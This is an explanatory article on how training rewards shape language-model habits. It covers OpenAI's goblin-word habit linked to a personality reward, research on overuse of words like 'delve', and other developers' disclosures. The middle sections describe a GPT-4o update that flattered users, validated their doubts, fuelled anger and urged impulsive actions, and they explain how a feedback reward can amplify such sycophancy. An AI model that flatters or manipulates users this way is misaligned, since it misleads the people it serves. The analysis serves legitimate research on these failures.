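For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. If future models mention fewer goblins, nobody will be able to tell which of the two changes caused the drop. It was too late to do either for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception only for creatures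 that are clearly relevant to the user's question.

Researchers have since used goblins to study how far a habit spreads beyond the context in which a model learned it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines a goblin habit under many system prompts, including an empty one, the Codex instruction and personas such as a merchant. In experiments like this, outside researchers can vary the training, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

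### Gremlins before the Nerdy personality

Some users saw these words in ChatGPT's answers much earlier. Ace Linguist's blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first "gremlin" in its writer's chats to 23 November 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to 27 March 2025. Both came before the Nerdy personality, which Fortune (2025) listed as "nerd" among the four personalities that arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

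Ace Linguist suspects that the words came from Tumblr, a social network where people jokingly call themselves gremlins and goblins, and that a casual tone brings them out. The writer always addressed Codex in an authoritative voice and had never seen such a word there. The evidence is one person's chats, with no count of the answers that lacked creatures, so it can help date the habit but not measure its growth.

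The dates show that the Nerdy reward didn't create the habit, but it could still have made the habit common. A reward amplifies what a model already writes, so a few mentions of gremlins in 2024 would be expected in that case. The dates do make the 175% increase harder to interpret, because some of it may have continued an earlier trend with a different cause.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI investigated a more serious change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was then using. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that over the following weekend, users complained on social media that its personality had suddenly become excitable and far too positive.

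OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Calling an ordinary question brilliant may be mostly a matter of style, but encouraging someone to act on an impulse is a change in substance, because the user gets different advice.

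By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### Which change was to blame?

OpenAI gave two explanations for GPT‑4o's flattery within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback, and describes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. In the second, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on those ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither explains the difference.

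The later account also names more possible causes. The update changed the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment is that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

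Invented figures can show how an extra reward might do this without any change to the main one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points less than a plain one on the main reward and 0.5 points more on users' ratings. If the starting model flatters in 20% of answers and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimum gives:

| Weight on main reward / user ratings | Net advantage of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
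|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −0.3 | 1% |
| 50% / 50% | +0.1 | 40% |

Both rewards score every answer exactly as before, and only their weights differ. A developer who examined each reward separately would miss the problem.

This one update may not have been solely responsible. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. If an earlier update had already made the model more sycophantic, a reward introduced in late April can't be the whole cause.

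### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured it. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

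The A/B test had another weakness. According to OpenAI's description, its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to earn those ratings should score well on them even if its answers haven't improved. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking one.

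### How the causal evidence compares

Neither case includes the retraining experiment that gave the strongest of the four tests in Mu and colleagues' work on refusals. The evidence otherwise differs a good deal:

| Evidence | Goblins | GPT-4o's flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1 | No figure |
| Scores from the suspected reward | Higher with creature words in 76.2% of datasets | No audit, only the remark that user feedback can favour agreement |
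| Behaviour during training | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt | No figures |
| What OpenAI withdrew | The prompt, then the reward and the data together | The whole update |

OpenAI's evidence against the Nerdy reward is much stronger than its evidence against the thumbs ratings, because it checked how the reward scored real outputs but only inferred what the ratings had done. Restoring the old GPT-4o reversed every change in the update at once, so the rollback is convincing evidence that the update as a whole caused most of the new flattery. For the same reason, it can't be used to isolate the effect of the ratings, or even to tell whether SFT or reinforcement learning contributed more.

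Other research makes it plausible that the ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's stated view often win preference comparisons. But the ratings may not have been the cause. In Blank and colleagues' controlled experiments, sycophancy rose sharply after DPO on preference pairs that didn't reward agreement.

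### Do people prefer "delve"?

ChatGPT's best-known habit was overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Outsiders can't audit the rewards behind this habit, but they can test whether people comparing answers prefer ones with such words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for this preference after an earlier attempt failed to find it.

That attempt, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had 201 participants in India compare scientific abstracts with and without 21 overused words. They showed no significant preference overall but tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had already learned to recognise it as a sign of ChatGPT. The study also found that the 21 words were much rarer in collections of news, Wikipedia text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary pretraining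 text is unlikely to explain their overuse. It found no support for a popular theory that the words reflect the English of the countries where labellers live.

For the new study, Juzek and Ward had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Instruct model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The base model used "nuanced" only once or twice in about 2.3 million words, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the increase is far too large to be chance. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the Instruct model had also gone through SFT. Juzek and Ward consider SFT an unlikely cause, but SFT could have passed on another assistant's habits.

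They then scored texts by how many of these words they contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. The Instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers discarded versions containing "delve" or the other well-known words, then picked 30 pairs of equal length in which one version had many of the remaining words and the other had few. Participants, mostly in Africa, preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

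Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave about 19. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, when it should be compared with 50%. The regression's standard error is 0.524/33.2, or about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. The evidence for a preference is therefore suggestive at best.

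If the preference is real, even a small one could matter. With a β of 0.05, a rate of 52.4% would make the odds of the model producing the richer version almost seven times as high. The result for "nuanced" fits the theory less well. The word had the largest increase of any, yet participants chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may now stand out to readers as "delve" does. If so, ratings from today's readers are a poor guide to what labellers liked when the model was being trained.

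Researchers have even less evidence about the causes of other verbal habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words when explicitly told to avoid them. It treats this rate as the combined effect of all training after pretraining, including SFT. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studies constructions like "not X but Y" in three Claude models. The models used them about twice as often as humans did in speeches, but only about a sixth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Boggia suspects preference training is the cause but calls this an inference, because the study includes no base models.

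### Accounts from other developers

Wu and colleagues reviewed what eight developers had disclosed about such habits up to 1 October 2026. They describe no other developer tracing a verbal habit to a particular reward, as OpenAI did. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models, and they warn that users' complaints can't show what in training caused a habit.

Xiaomi's account of its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model comes closest. Soon after its release on 22 September, the model turned out to repeat tool calls, sending the same request to the same piece of software more than once in a single response. Xiaomi replaced it on 25 September with a new version under the same name, then published a diagnosis. The report covers the model's behavior as an agent and contains no measurements of stock phrases. Because the name did not change, anyone studying the model could mistake tests from before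 and after 25 September for tests of the same version.

Anthropic publishes a measurement of sycophancy, which it defines as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. In about 4,000 automated investigations of each model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for its predecessor, Opus 5. These scores compare two finished models, so they can't show which training stage or reward lowered the average. Anthropic also says on Opus 5.5's release page that the model now puts its main point earlier, after users complained about jargon and opaque phrasing.
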